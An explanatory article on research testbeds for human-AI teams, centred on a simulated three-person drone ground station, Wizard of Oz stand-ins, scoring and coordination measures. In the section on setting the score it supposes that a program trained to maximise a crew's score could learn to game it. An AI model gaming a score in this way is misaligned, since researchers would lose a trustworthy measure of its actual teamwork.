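# Research testbeds for human-AI teaming: studying teams in synthetic environments before the AI exists

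## What a human-AI team is, and what a testbed for one does

Human-AI teaming is the study of groups in which people and artificial agents do a job together. Much of the research takes place in testbeds, which are controlled tasks, on screens or with real robots, that let researchers record how a team works. Researchers often use them to learn how people would behave alongside an AI that is not yet finished.

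One such testbed, at Arizona State University, is the ground station of a simulated drone. Three people sit at consoles and send the aircraft from target to target to take reconnaissance photographs. The pilot controls airspeed, heading and altitude, the photographer sets the camera, and the navigator plans the route. Each needs something from the other two, so they talk over headsets or type messages. Researchers then replace the pilot with a computer program. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) describes a version in which the program types messages to the two remaining people, including requests to the navigator for the next waypoint much like those a human pilot would send.

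### Teams, tools and supervised machines

Writers on human-AI teams rely on a definition of a team from Salas and colleagues (1992), one of the prominent definitions collected in *From Teams in Organizations to Organizing in Teams* (DeChurch, Carter and colleagues, 2017). Under this definition, a team has at least two members, each with a specific role, who depend on and adapt to one another as they work towards "a common and valued goal". *Theoretical Underpinning of Interactive Team Cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues) contrasts a typing pool with a surgical team. The typists are only a group, because they all do the same work and could each do it alone. The surgeon, the nurse and the anaesthesiologist are a team because they do different work and none of them can finish without the others.

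A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one artificial agent with distinct roles who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Researchers also call this a human-autonomy team or human-agent team. Some definitions are broader. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) requires only a common goal, so a worker and a robotic arm that helps fit a car door count as a team.

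Tools are clearly not teammates. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, none of which depends on the soldier. Supervised automation is harder to classify because it acts. In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches whether the system is running normally and steps in when it is not. An autopilot works this way, and *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares setting its heading to choosing a floor in an automated lift. The paper contrasts this with an autonomous drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. The pilot cannot verify everything the drone will do and has to count on it for help in a fight.

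Like an autopilot, the program in the drone crew holds heading and altitude. But it also has to get speed and altitude limits from the navigator and wait for the photographer to report a good picture before it flies on. Any of the three crew members can delay the other two. Because of this mutual dependence, the program might be called a teammate, though some researchers object to that term altogether. The dependence does not make the program an equal, and the National Academies' committee expects a human to be in charge of the team.

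One common arrangement is a borderline case of a team. For example, a program suggests the breed of a dog in a photograph, and a person then decides on the label. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers and found this arrangement, which they call the AI Assistant, in 18 of them, more than any other. The person and the program have different roles and a common goal, but the person could label every picture unaided and always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli find it difficult to say how the program is more than a tool, and by the test of mutual dependence it is a tool, or very nearly. It is closer to a teammate when it has something the person lacks, such as the hidden information available to the program in their sample's box-sorting experiments.

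Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition would remove 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%. It would exclude 18 because the AI is only a tool, and 7 because the person and the program have the same role, as when both drive cars and score goals in the video game *Rocket League*. Excluding those 7 is hard to defend, because two forwards who pass to each other are a team in any ordinary sense. The objection to the other 18 is stronger, because they have little in common with the drone crew besides the name.

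Whether people see a machine as a teammate is a poor test of whether it is one, because people can warm to a machine even when nothing depends on it. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, draws strong social responses and has almost no autonomy. Such beliefs still deserve study because they affect behaviour. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues recount, about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent said it was a teammate.

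### How much the members depend on each other

Interdependence is how much one member needs information, resources or action from another to do the task. Researchers grade it on a four-level scale that goes back to James Thompson's 1967 work on organisations. Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne (1993), in *Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups*, used the four levels as experimental conditions. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, consider interdependence probably the most important difference between testbeds.

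| Level | How the work moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members work separately and the results add up | Workers in a call centre |
| Sequential | Work passes one way, from each member to the next | An assembly line |
| Reciprocal | Two members pass work back and forth | A person and a program passing the ball in *Rocket League* |
| Team, or intensive | Any member may have to deal with any other | The drone's pilot, photographer and navigator |

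The dog-breed assistant is at the sequential level. Hughes and Habli found no pooled teams in their sample, and the teams were spread fairly evenly across the other levels.

A designer can set how much interdependence a task requires, but the team partly decides how much actually occurs. DeChurch and colleagues point out that two teams can carry out nearly identical tasks, one with constant exchange and the other with almost none. Arthur and colleagues, working in a military setting in 2005, therefore showed team members a chart of workflow patterns and asked which one resembled their own. Raters gave higher ratings to tasks that the researchers had designed to be more interdependent, and they agreed well with one another. Asiala and colleagues caution that such answers record how members perceive the work, which may differ from how it actually flows.

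Arthur's group also listed the activities of a tank crew and asked how much each one required working with others. One item, aiming, is taskwork, a part of the job that one trained person can do. Another, timing the tank's movement with the gunner's shots, is teamwork, because it consists entirely of fitting one person's actions to another's. The distinction matters for artificial teammates because a program can be very good at taskwork and bad at teamwork. For example, a program flying an aircraft might hold its altitude to the metre but never tell the photographer that the aircraft has arrived.

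### Testbeds, simulators and benchmarks

A testbed is a reusable setting, virtual or physical, in which teams do a controlled task while researchers record their behaviour. The drone ground station is virtual. Cooke also describes a physical one, a model town where small driverless robot cars share the streets with others that people drive remotely. Many researchers adapt a commercial video game. Hughes and Habli count 17 papers that did so, two of them with *Overcooked*, a game about preparing and delivering meals.

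A synthetic task environment is a testbed based on a real job. Its designers work out what the job demands of people's thinking and coordination, then build a task that makes the same demands without copying the job's equipment. *Acquiring Team-Level Command and Control Skill for UAV Operation* (Cooke, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006) places it between highly artificial psychology laboratory tasks and studies in the field or in high-fidelity simulations, where researchers often cannot control the conditions. Simplifying the job also keeps training short. In one of the drone studies, participants had half an hour of slides and half an hour of practice before their first mission.

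A training simulator can look much like a testbed to a participant, but it has a different purpose. The simulator exists to teach a job, so a missing switch is a defect, and it has succeeded if the trainee can later fly the aircraft. Researchers using a testbed want to change one thing about the team, hold the rest steady and record every message. Their participants don't need to learn how to do the job outside the experiment. Some software serves both purposes.

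An AI benchmark gives a model a set of problems and marks its answers, with no teammate present. The National Academies argue that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' separate performances, and that research on how well an AI system performs alone generally overlooks what the system must do for the people around it. A testbed instead scores the team as a whole. A more capable program could even lower that score by flooding its teammates with messages or failing to pass on information they need.

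Asiala and colleagues classify testbeds by interdependence, by how directly the task relates to the setting where the AI will eventually work, and by how sophisticated an agent the environment can accommodate. Basic research into why people come to trust an agent may call for high interdependence and a sophisticated agent but only moderate resemblance to a real job. Evaluating one product for one use may require a testbed that is high on all three dimensions. Asiala and colleagues found established measures only for interdependence, and they treat the other two dimensions as largely matters of judgement.

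### What researchers measure

The simplest measure is the outcome, which in the drone task is mainly the number of targets the crew photographs correctly. Researchers also measure team process, meaning who tells whom what, when, and whether the other person had to ask first. They measure it using message logs and observers' ratings.

Other measures concern the state of the people. Workload is how demanding a person finds the task, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index. Situation awareness is how well a person or team understands what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Trust is the willingness to depend on a teammate when doing so is risky. Some studies also record heart rate, brain activity or facial expression.

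Teams with similar scores can differ in how well their members work together. Cooke compared ten crews that had a program as pilot with ten all-human crews of ordinary participants, and found no statistical difference in their performance scores. But the crews with the program processed targets less efficiently, exchanged fewer status updates and repeated more requests for information. With only ten crews of each kind, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in scores. Even so, the message record showed a fault in the program's teamwork that a designer could not have found from the score.

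### Team cognition as an activity

The attention to messages is based on a theory of team cognition, the way teams make decisions and assess situations as a unit. On the older view, team cognition is in the members' heads, and a team thinks well when its members hold similar knowledge. Researchers can test each member's knowledge and compare the results. Cooke, Gorman and colleagues, in *Interactive team cognition* (2013), proposed instead that team cognition is an activity, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. On this view, a team's thinking consists largely of its members' exchanges, so researchers can study it by studying those exchanges.

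Cooke describes two experiments with all-human drone crews that support the idea. In one, eleven crews flew a series of 40-minute missions. Their scores rose over about four missions and then levelled off, but what the members knew, individually and together, changed mostly around the first mission. After that, their process kept improving and their communication became more standard.

In the other experiment, crews flew five missions and then took a break of either three to five or ten to thirteen weeks. The researchers then formed 39 crews from the 117 participants for three more missions. Some people returned to their old partners and others got new ones. Scores fell after the break in every condition except intact crews with the short break. Team process improved in the crews with new partners but not in the intact ones, although knowledge had not changed in either. Working with new partners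 seems to have taught people something about coordination that the knowledge tests did not detect.

A finding of no change in knowledge is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. Lyons and colleagues also cite evidence for the older view, from research in which teams performed better when their members shared mental models, meaning organised expectations about the equipment, the task and each other. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because people also come to share expectations by talking. The theory's firmest consequence is for method, since 117 participants yield only 39 observations when the team is the unit of analysis. This is one reason why experiments in this field look small.

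If coordination depends on passing information at the right time, an artificial teammate needs more than the ability to understand and produce language. Cooke says that people coordinate in sometimes subtle ways that a program may lack, and expects the program's failures to show which of these the task requires.

### From command-and-control crews to mixed ones

Research on military teams in the field dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers have also studied the crews of nuclear submarines and Antarctic expeditions. Psychologists of that period mostly studied how groups affect their members. As DeChurch and colleagues recount, interest later shifted to the patterns of interaction that make a team perform well. Studies of tactical teams in training, published between 1989 and 1995, found that the most successful ones communicated clearly, offered help and took on additional tasks when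 needed.

Command and control is the work of directing people and vehicles from a distance. It suited the laboratory because its operators already sat at screens, and a researcher could reproduce most of what they saw and heard in one room. Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004) applied this approach to drones in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*. Rosen et al., in *Tightly Coupling Cognition*, note that team research had dealt mostly with how members coordinate their actions, and much less with planning and problem solving.

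The all-human experiments gave researchers a task they understood and records of how ordinary crews learn it. When the program replaced the human pilot, they could compare its crews with all-human crews on the same missions. In other experiments, a hidden person has acted as the program. *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions*, by Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues including Cooke and Gorman, describes a testbed the group has since built for teams of astronauts, robots and ground controllers on Earth, the Moon and Mars, who must coordinate despite delayed messages.

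## The argument for studying teams before the AI exists

In a talk at a defence systems conference in April 2019, Cooke argued for studying human-AI teams early. One of her examples was a search for victims in a collapsed building, which her laboratory simulates in the video game *Minecraft*. A robot searches inside the building while a human rescuer waits outside with a map, and the two exchange text messages. The rescuer has to find out which victims need help immediately and mark them on the map, along with any changes to the structure. A hidden person plays the robot. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method and the hidden person the wizard.

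The experiment compares explanations from the robot that are tailored to the rescuer with explanations that are not. If the tailored explanations help, roboticists have a reason to build a robot that tracks what the rescuer knows, and if they make no difference, the roboticists can work on something else. Cooke claims that the method lets concerns about teaming "drive development of autonomy", her word for the machine teammate. The alternative is to build the robot first and find out afterwards how well rescuers work with it.

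Her argument has four premises:

1. A team's results depend on how its members interact as well as on how skilled each of them is.
2. Knowledge about that interaction is worth most before developers fix the design of the AI.
3. A stand-in can produce the AI's behaviour in advance.
4. What researchers learn with the stand-in also holds for the real system.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the last one is false, for example, the *Minecraft* experiment shows only how rescuers interact with a person pretending to be a robot.

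The National Academies committee made a related recommendation in its 2022 report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Research Objective 10-7, one of the report's 57, calls for flexible testbeds for evaluating human-AI teams. Ideally, researchers could swap one dataset, algorithm or decision aid for another without rebuilding the testbed, and both programmers and people who study human behaviour could use it. The committee also wants the testbeds to include enough real-world data to study an AI system's blind spots (conditions in which it unexpectedly fails) and its drift (the loss of accuracy as the world changes).

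Objective 10-7 is broader than Cooke's case because the committee also wants to use the testbeds after a system enters service, whenever its software or surroundings change significantly. The committee relies partly on her group's drone experiments, so the objective is not an independent endorsement of her case.

### Interaction and individual skill

The experiment that compared drone crews flown by a program with crews of ordinary participants also had a third group of ten crews. Their pilot was an experimenter who knew the job well and followed a script for when to ask for information and when to pass it on. These crews outscored both other groups. Cooke concludes that one teammate who excels at coordination can improve the whole team's coordination. But the experimenter also had more experience in the pilot's job, so the result does not separate the effect of coordination from that of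 individual skill.

The comparison between the other two groups fits the premise poorly. The crews with the program coordinated worse but did not score measurably worse, and if interaction matters, one would expect them to have missed more targets. Cooke points out that nothing went wrong on these missions, and that coordination is especially important when something does. Her group later put crews through a series of deliberate faults, and the six best crews had better team process than the rest. This fits her explanation, but it is only a correlation, and some crews may have had abler people who were good at both teamwork and the task.

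A study of hospital teams comes closer to isolating coordination. Sandra Hinski, in a 2017 dissertation at Arizona State that Cooke describes, adapted the experimenter's approach for teams practising resuscitation. Before a simulated emergency, the doctors leading the teams spent five to ten minutes studying a communication model. Under the model, for instance, they had to ask the nurse for the patient's history if the nurse did not offer it, and ask for a drug or a shock if it was more than ten seconds late. According to the National Academies, this coaching improved team process. Ten minutes of reading is unlikely to have made the doctors better at medicine, so better coordination is the most likely explanation. Some of the errors Hinski counted were failures to follow instructions the doctors had just studied, such as introducing themselves, but she also counted delays to the first shock,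 which matter directly to a patient.

The drone program also affected how its human teammates behaved. It could communicate in restricted English but did not anticipate what the others needed to know. The National Academies recount that over time its teammates adopted the same habits and became less forthcoming, and coordination eventually broke down across the team. Testing the program alone could not have revealed this, because the harm came from changes in how its teammates behaved.

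A similar problem arises when a person checks a program's decisions. If each would misjudge one case in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only one case in a hundred. But the National Academies cite studies from the 1990s in which people overseeing an automated system were more likely to make an error when the system recommended it. The people's judgements were not independent of the system's, so nobody could calculate the accuracy of the pair from the accuracy of each. In some cases, the pair may do worse than the person alone.

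Research on all-human teams also supports the premise. Lyons and colleagues report that teams whose members volunteer information generally perform better than teams whose members wait for questions. Together, these findings support the premise Cooke needs, that interaction matters in addition to skill. They do not show that interaction matters equally in every task. Interaction should matter little in a call centre where each worker handles separate calls, and the drone results suggest that even a highly interdependent crew can perform adequately with poor coordination when conditions are routine.

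### The value of knowing early

Human-systems integration is the practice of taking the people who will use a system into account throughout its design. According to the National Academies, its practitioners agree that designers should consider the context of use from the start, including who the users are, how people and machines divide the work, what situations can arise, and what organisation surrounds them. Designers who neglect this context may produce a system that people refuse to use, or can use only with elaborate workarounds.

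An AI system's design is easier to change before anyone has built it. Deciding at that stage that the system should volunteer information means changing a document, while making the same decision later may mean collecting new training data, redesigning the interface and retraining the staff. Engineers also need early findings in a form they can use. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, therefore turns research findings into a set of requirements that developers can adapt to their own projects.

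The committee's main example of a failure to consider context is a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results took up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes. Its accuracy was above 90%, which its developers described as specialist level.

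Google researchers then studied how nurses used the program in 11 clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program required better images than poorly resourced clinics could provide. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images.

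Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The program also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection held up the whole clinic. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

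The National Academies overstate the problem when they conclude that the system "proved unusable" in the clinics. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the system could let nurses identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) also reports favourable results, from a trial that followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the trial. For cases that threatened the patient's sight, the program was 94.7% accurate, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who checked the images, a difference that could easily be chance. The program found 91.4% of these cases and the specialists found 84.8%.

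So a program of this kind can match specialists' accuracy in a working clinic. Most of the problems in the 11 clinics arose when work passed from the nurse to the program or from the program to the next appointment. This further supports the premise that interaction matters. The nurse and the program form a simple team, because the program depends on her to take the photograph and she depends on it for an immediate grade.

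The case also gives some support to the premise about timing. The researchers learned about the lighting and the internet connections after the developers had trained the program and set its quality threshold. But Beede describes how they fixed one problem during the study by changing the procedure, so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records instead of automatically referring every such patient. Learning about a problem late therefore matters less when the remedy is a new procedure than when it is a new model.

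The case most directly supports early study in the place where people will use the system, which a laboratory testbed does not provide. A simulated eye clinic would probably have had good lighting and fast internet, unless its designers already knew that real clinics often did not. Once they knew, they could have used a testbed to compare several ways of handling rejected images before any patient made an unnecessary journey. The fieldwork has to come first, and researchers who build synthetic task environments usually begin by interviewing or observing people who do the real job.

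The committee contrasts the Thai clinics with successful healthcare machine-learning systems described in a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues. The developers of those systems had worked much more closely with users, going back and forth with them during design. The contrast is suggestive, but the successful projects may also have had more money, easier tasks or better-equipped hospitals. The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on interaction because it comes largely from cases like these and from practitioners' experience.

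Modern software also often lacks a fixed design. Many developers deliver a first version early and then improve it every few weeks, so they can easily act on some late discoveries. But the National Academies warn that a small change in software can have unexpected effects, and that leaving users to discover them is particularly dangerous in safety-critical work. They recommend testing with users before any update that affects how people interact with the system. For software of this kind, the best time to learn about interaction recurs before each release.

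### Stand-ins and transfer as empirical claims

The argument assumes that a stand-in can produce the AI's behaviour and that the results carry over to the real AI. Both assumptions are empirical. Cooke states in *The Future Workforce* that testbeds and the Wizard of Oz method can provide data on how people interact with robots and AI before developers have built them. They can, but whether the data describe the eventual machine depends on how well the human wizard imitates it. For example, a wizard might volunteer useful information out of human habit, whereas the drone program failed to volunteer it.

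Results may also fail to carry over to real human-AI teams. The National Academies committee says it is an open question whether models of human teams, or of teams of people and animals, suit human-AI teams at all. It adds that most team research covers groups that work together for hours, usually in one place, whereas military teams may be spread out and last much longer. Settling these points requires comparing stand-ins with working programs, and testbeds with real work.

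### Nobody knows what future AI will be like

An obvious objection is that researchers cannot imitate a machine whose nature they do not know. They might spend years studying a teammate that speaks in stilted phrases, and developers might then build one that speaks fluently and fails in an entirely different way. The National Academies describe a related difficulty for engineers. Most methods for writing requirements assume that software behaves the same way every time, but systems based on machine learning may reason in ways that even their designers do not understand.

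Experiments can produce findings that apply to future AI without predicting what that AI will be. A typical finding is that a crew processes targets more slowly if a teammate does not volunteer information. This can be true whether the teammate is a program built from hand-written rules or a language model that nobody had thought of at the time of the experiment. Researchers can also try out several possible teammates and recommend the one that works best, since developers have some choice about what they build. The flexibility that Objective 10-7 calls for would let researchers replace a stand-in with a real program when one became available.

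This is a good reply for behaviour a designer can choose, such as how often a program sends messages or how much it explains. It is much less convincing for failures nobody has imagined, because a wizard can only act out a failure that someone has scripted. The committee itself holds that a testbed without real-world uncertainty will miss something essential.

### Whether AI should be a teammate at all

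Some researchers think the whole approach starts from the wrong model. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose 2021 argument the National Academies quote at length, doubts that designers can build systems that live up to the word "teammate". He asks whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He would rather call such systems supertools, tele-bots or active appliances. These names make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person remains in control. They also leave designers free to consider kinds of help that no human colleague would give.

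The committee's answer is that what a member does makes it a teammate. Military units have long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals without mistaking them for people or expecting them to give orders. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the search teams included people, trained dogs and drones, each searching in its own way. On this view, calling a machine a teammate does not imply that it is humanlike, has equal authority or is outside human control. The committee also argues that more capable machines need more coordination with the people around them, so thinking in terms of teams becomes more useful as AI improves.

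The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The committee explains what researchers mean by "teammate", whereas Shneiderman worries about what users will expect when they hear it, and a careful definition in a report does little to change those expectations. The National Academies accept part of his point. They acknowledge that people treat even robot vacuum cleaners as if they were alive, and they consider it misleading to give an AI system humanlike features. Researchers could test the disagreement by describing the same program to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate, then seeing which group relied on it more when it was wrong.

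The case for early study holds whoever is right. A supertool that delivers information too late delays its user as much as a late teammate would, and its designers would benefit as much from finding out early. The objection is stronger against experiments in which the wizard chats like a colleague, because they build in the humanlike model that Shneiderman rejects, and their results may be of little use for designing anything else. Cooke herself advises against copying humans and their roles, and asks whether machines and people might communicate better through something other than natural language.

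### Capable AI has already arrived

In 2022, the National Academies committee listed four main limits of AI. AI systems performed poorly outside the situations covered by their programming or training data. They struggled to recognise objects in noisy conditions and to process natural language. They could contain hidden biases, and those based on machine learning had no model of cause and effect. The committee concluded that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", though it expected the list to change.

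Part of the list is now out of date. Language models hold fluent conversations, and many can carry out long tasks by operating other software. The committee's broader forecast about novel situations also looks much less certain than it did. A researcher who wants an artificial teammate that can read and write messages no longer needs a hidden person to play the part. A real program that can do so is usually the better choice, because it makes the mistakes an actual AI makes.

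An AI that communicates fluently may still be a poor teammate, since the drone program could also communicate but coordinated badly. In *Old Theories, New Teams*, Nols, Ulfert and Gevers argue that human-AI teams often struggle to adapt in changing environments and that traditional team theories do not fully account for such teams. The paper is theoretical, however, and this claim is a starting point for its framework, not a measurement of what the newest models can do in a team.

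Capable AI narrows the case for stand-ins, but they still have uses, such as studying roles and abilities that developers have not yet built. A language model can write the robot's side of the conversation in the *Minecraft* search, but it does not provide a body that can climb through rubble. Researchers might also imitate close knowledge of one's teammates before AI has it. The National Academies note that members of a very good team, such as a basketball team, adjust to how each teammate is doing on a given day, and they think this is probably an optimistic goal for AI.

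Stand-ins are also useful for studying rare failures, and this use becomes more important as programs improve. Suppose a program makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every thousand missions. With 40-minute missions, like those in the drone testbed, researchers would have to observe more than 660 hours of flying, on average, to see it once. They would then have one crew's response and nothing to compare it with. Researchers can instead inject the failure at a planned moment, so that every crew faces the same problem at the same point. In the drone experiment with deliberate faults, the wizard pretended to misunderstand messages at targets chosen beforehand. The National Academies similarly recommend simulated training scenarios that include unusual and novel events.

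Finally, a capable model may exist long before anyone has designed the team around it. A hospital that buys one still has to decide what it may do without approval, whom it should alert, and when it should stay silent because the staff are busy. Researchers can give the real model different instructions in a testbed and compare the resulting teams. Although the AI already exists by then, they can do this before the hospital settles how its staff will use it.

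## How a real job is turned into a synthetic task

The drone task reproduces some of the mental work of controlling a Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the US military used for reconnaissance. Cooke's group began the project at New Mexico State University in 1997 and moved it to Arizona State in 2003. Steven Shope of the company US Positioning developed the laboratory. To turn the job into a laboratory task, the designers had to decide which of its demands to keep, what each crew member would know and control, how to score a crew, which missions to write, what to record and how much training to give.

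### Studying the job and choosing what to keep

Designers usually begin with interviews and observation as part of a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people in a job have to know, what they decide and where they run into trouble. Gugerty, DeBoom, Walker and Burns published a cognitive task analysis of Predator ground control at Indian Springs, Nevada, in 1999, and Cooke's group built its synthetic task from it.

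The design of the task depends on what the researchers want to study as well as on the analysis of the job. Cooke and colleagues describe designing the task as applying a filter to the real job. Other laboratories used the same job to build tasks that exercise a single operator's skills. Cooke's group wanted to study teams, so it kept planning, replanning, decision-making and coordination. It replaced the Predator's controls with its own, which take much less time to learn.

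The group kept the way operators talk. Predator crews speak over headsets while looking at screens, even when they sit side by side, and participants in the laboratory do the same. One of the group's experiments compared ten crews who shared a room with ten whose members were apart, and found no difference in team performance. Because everyone used a headset, the experiment did not test whether crews would do better talking face to face.

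In *From Cognitive Task Analysis to Simulation*, Hess, MacMillan and colleagues describe a synthetic team task based on another military job, that of weapons directors on AWACS, an airborne radar aircraft. They too kept some details of the job and simplified others.

### Dividing information and controls

If one person can do the whole task, the others have no reason to talk to that person. The drone task prevents this by giving each role something that another role needs.

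| Role | Controls | Knows | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Airspeed, heading and altitude | The state of the aircraft's systems | The next waypoint and its restrictions; the altitude and speed that suit the camera |
| Navigator | The route | Which waypoints are targets; the speed and altitude restrictions | Word that the picture is good |
| Photographer | Camera settings and shutter | The state of the camera; what a good picture looks like | A suitable altitude and airspeed |

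In the basic version of Blocks World for Teams, a game about fetching coloured blocks, one player could probably finish alone, but more slowly. Teams can do reasonably well in such a game with almost no coordination, so it is a poor place to study coordination.

In the drone task, the three crew members' training and information partly overlap. To test how much it matters to keep them ignorant of one another's work, the researchers let members of ten crews discuss the task during breaks and look at each other's screens, while members of eight other crews could do neither. Team performance did not differ between the two conditions. With 18 crews, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that crew members depend on one another mainly because each has different controls and current information. For example, a pilot who understands the navigator's job in general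 still has to wait for the next set of restrictions.

### Setting the score

A crew starts with 1,000 points, and the software subtracts points for being slow to photograph targets, being slow to reach other critical waypoints, and the time each member leaves a warning or an alarm unattended. The researchers set the weight of each penalty in advance, based on how important they judged it to be. The score therefore reflects their opinion of what a good crew does, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two crews.

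An early version of the score used the proportion of targets photographed. The group replaced it with a rate, because a proportion can penalise a crew for a mission in which it did more work. For example, if a crew photographs all 9 targets in an easy 40-minute mission and then 12 of 20 in a hard mission of the same length, its rate rises from 0.225 to 0.3 pictures a minute, but its proportion falls from 100% to 60%.

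The group also removed penalties from the team score for mistakes that only one person could make, such as running short of film. Each person has an individual score, in which the pilot, for example, loses points for straying off course and the navigator for errors in planning the route. The group gave a missed or slow photograph more weight in the team's score than in the photographer's, because a late picture may be the fault of any of the three.

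People who understand how a task is scored can exploit the scoring. The group recruited five expert crews to find out how well anyone could do, and one of the highest-scoring crews was made up of the laboratory's own experimenters, who knew how to game the system. Ordinary participants are unlikely to discover the same tricks in a few hours, but a program trained to maximise the score might well learn them. Its score is therefore a doubtful measure of teamwork unless researchers also look at how it earned the points.

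### Writing the scenarios

A scenario in the drone task consists of a set of waypoints from a library and starting conditions, so researchers can write a new mission without changing the software. Easy missions have nine targets and hard ones have 20. Researchers can also interrupt a mission with a "roadblock", an unexpected change such as a new target or a fault in a communication channel.

The task's difficulty has to be set so that it reveals differences between team arrangements. If every crew photographs every target, experimenters cannot tell a good arrangement from a bad one. Asiala and colleagues want a testbed in which researchers can also adjust uncertainty, time pressure, the amount of information and how much of it is reliable. Changing one of these at a time lets researchers identify what caused a crew's difficulties. If two missions differ in both the number of targets and the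 quality of the messages, researchers cannot tell which of the two caused the difficulties.

New scenarios also show whether crews have learned the task or only memorised a route. In the group's first experiment, the seventh and tenth missions used unfamiliar scenarios. The change did not affect the crews' scores, so their learning was not specific to the old route.

### Recording actions and messages

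In the original laboratory, participants pressed a button to talk and chose who would hear them. The intercom recorded who spoke, to whom, and when the speaker pressed and released the button. Other software recorded how the crew used its equipment, and cameras filmed each person from behind. Two experimenters watched from the next room and could see any participant's screen.

The group later switched from voice to typed messages, partly because command centres increasingly use text and partly to accommodate an artificial pilot. Text also saves researchers from transcribing speech. Timestamped logs cover the aircraft, the controls and the messages, so a researcher can see when the navigator sent a speed limit, whether the pilot slowed down and how long that took.

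The logs don't record everything researchers want to know. At two random moments in each mission, an experimenter questioned each member and then the whole crew, asking, for example, how many targets they expected to have photographed by the end. Researchers used the accuracy of the answers to measure situation awareness, and it predicted team performance in the group's first two experiments. Each of the two experimenters also rated the crew's behaviour separately. Some ratings covered specific events, such as whether the crew discussed its performance within five minutes of finishing a mission.

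### Training each person first

Before they fly together, participants work alone through three sets of slides, each followed by a multiple-choice test. Anyone who gets an answer wrong goes back to the slides and corrects it, and an experimenter helps if the second answer is also wrong. Participants then get hands-on practice. The whole process takes about an hour and a half.

This training ensures that everyone can do their own job before the first mission, so poor results are less likely to come from someone who cannot work the camera. Asiala and colleagues warn that complex commercial games can take a long time to learn. Until players are competent, their mistakes may hide any effect of the experiment. If people can learn a task in 90 minutes, a laboratory can use students instead of trained operators.

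### One target from start to finish

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best order of communication at each target as information, negotiation and feedback. The navigator tells the pilot about the target. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude, an airspeed and camera settings. Finally, the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good.

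The following example is invented, including the times, altitudes and speeds.

| Mission clock | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Information | The navigator tells the pilot that the next waypoint is a target, with an altitude limit of 2,000 to 3,000 feet and a speed limit of 200 to 250 knots |
| 12:40 | Negotiation | The pilot proposes 2,800 feet. The photographer needs to be at 2,500 or lower, and they settle on 2,400 feet and 210 knots |
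| 14:30 | Feedback | The photographer tells the pilot and the navigator that the picture is good, and the pilot turns towards the next waypoint |

The crew can fail at any of these points even if each person is competent. If the navigator forgets the altitude limit, the pilot may agree to an altitude that the rules forbid. If the photographer takes a good picture but does not mention it, the pilot may stay near the target and use up time the crew could have spent on the next target.

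### The coordination score

*Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009) defines coordination as the timely and adaptive push and pull of information. Pushing information means sending it before anyone asks, and pulling it means requesting it. Counting messages would not show whether they were timely, so *Team coordination dynamics* (Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke, 2010) introduced kappa, a measure that tracks coordination from moment to moment. Kappa reduces the timing of information, negotiation and feedback at each target to one number.

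Such a measure uses intervals like those in the invented example, where negotiation begins 40 seconds after the information arrives and feedback comes 110 seconds later, for a total of 150 seconds. Suppose that at the next target the pilot and the photographer start negotiating at 17:00, before they have heard from the navigator. The restrictions arrive at 17:50 and rule out the altitude they chose. They start again, and the photographer confirms the picture at 19:30. This target also takes 150 seconds from the first message to the last, so total time would not distinguish the two targets.

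A simple ratio separates them. Let I, N and F be the times of information, negotiation and feedback, and calculate

(N − I) / (F − I).

For the first target this is 40/150, or about 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the time passed before negotiation began. For the second it is −50/100, or −0.5, which is negative because the crew negotiated before it had the information. Both the ratio and the times are made up for illustration, and the ratio's values should not be compared with published kappa scores.

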